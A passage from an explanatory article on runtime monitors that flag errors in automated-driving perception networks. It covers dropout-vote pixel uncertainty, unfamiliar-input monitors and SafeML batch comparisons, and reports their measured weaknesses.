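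The researchers, who work at the automotive supplier ZF, use such an estimate to judge a network's performance in traffic, where there are no labels. Their network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They add dropout layers after training, run several passes and count the votes for each class at each pixel. If a class receives a share s of the votes, the uncertainty of the pixel is

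1 − e^(largest s) / Σ e^s,

where the sum covers every class with at least one vote. If all five passes choose "road", the uncertainty is 0. If three choose "road" and two "person", it is 1 − 1.82 / (1.82 + 1.49) = 0.45.

Because every pixel gets a class, the pixels showing a missed pedestrian still have uncertainty values. But Vogt and colleagues average the values over the whole image before applying a threshold. If the pedestrian covers 4,000 pixels of a 1280 × 720 image, an uncertainty of 0.45 at all of them raises the average by only 0.002. The average is better suited to detecting changes to the whole scene, such as nightfall or snow. The researchers propose warning the driver, slowing down or moving to a safe state as the average rises. To save computation, they can run one pass on each of several consecutive images instead of several passes on one.

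Other monitors measure unfamiliarity directly by comparing new inputs with the training data, as the nearest-neighbour check does. In tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, three such monitors had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.54 at recognising everyday photographs in which the detector had missed someone, which is barely better than chance. On the unfamiliar image types, the AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Most misses occur in ordinary scenes, for instance when one person stands partly behind another. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs therefore can't replace one for missed objects.

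### Comparing batches of signs with the training data

Aslansefat and colleagues introduced SafeML, a statistical check that compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data, in 2020. *Keep your Distance* (2022) presents a framework for setting the batch size and threshold, and calculates how many samples the comparison needs to distinguish the two distributions.

A year later, *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* replaced the yes-or-no answer with an uncertainty between 0 and 1. The researchers assembled batches with a known share of misread signs, measured each batch's distance from the training data and fitted a curve from distance to error rate. Their classifier correctly read 99.6% of clean German traffic signs but about 64% in a test set with artificial defects. They calibrated the curve on images with fog and frost and used batches of 50 images. The table gives the results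 for the simplest distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A batch counts as bad if the classifier misreads more than half of its signs.

| Defects in the test | Batches rejected | Rejected needlessly | Bad batches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in calibration | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Frost and snow | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Motion blur and defocus | 13 | 5 | 0 |

With new defects, the estimate still caught most bad batches, but up to half of its alarms were false. When the researchers lowered the limit to 40% misread signs, it rejected 139 batches, 16 of them needlessly, and missed 15 bad ones. The older fixed threshold rejected 89 batches, 72 of them needlessly, and missed 97 bad ones. The comparison is only rough because these counts imply different totals of bad batches, 138 and 114.

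A batch in which the classifier misreads 20 of 50 signs would still count as good under the looser limit, though that error rate is too high for any car to rely on. A single unfamiliar sign also has little effect, because replacing one image in a batch of 50 changes the batch's cumulative distribution by at most 1/50, or 0.02, however unusual the new image is.

Researchers have since extended SafeML to time series and regression and used it in robotics and in drone inspection of wind turbines, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025). One version applies the comparison to the network's internal features. The German specification DIN SPEC 92005, on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists setting the threshold as a challenge, although other researchers have proposed ways to automate it.
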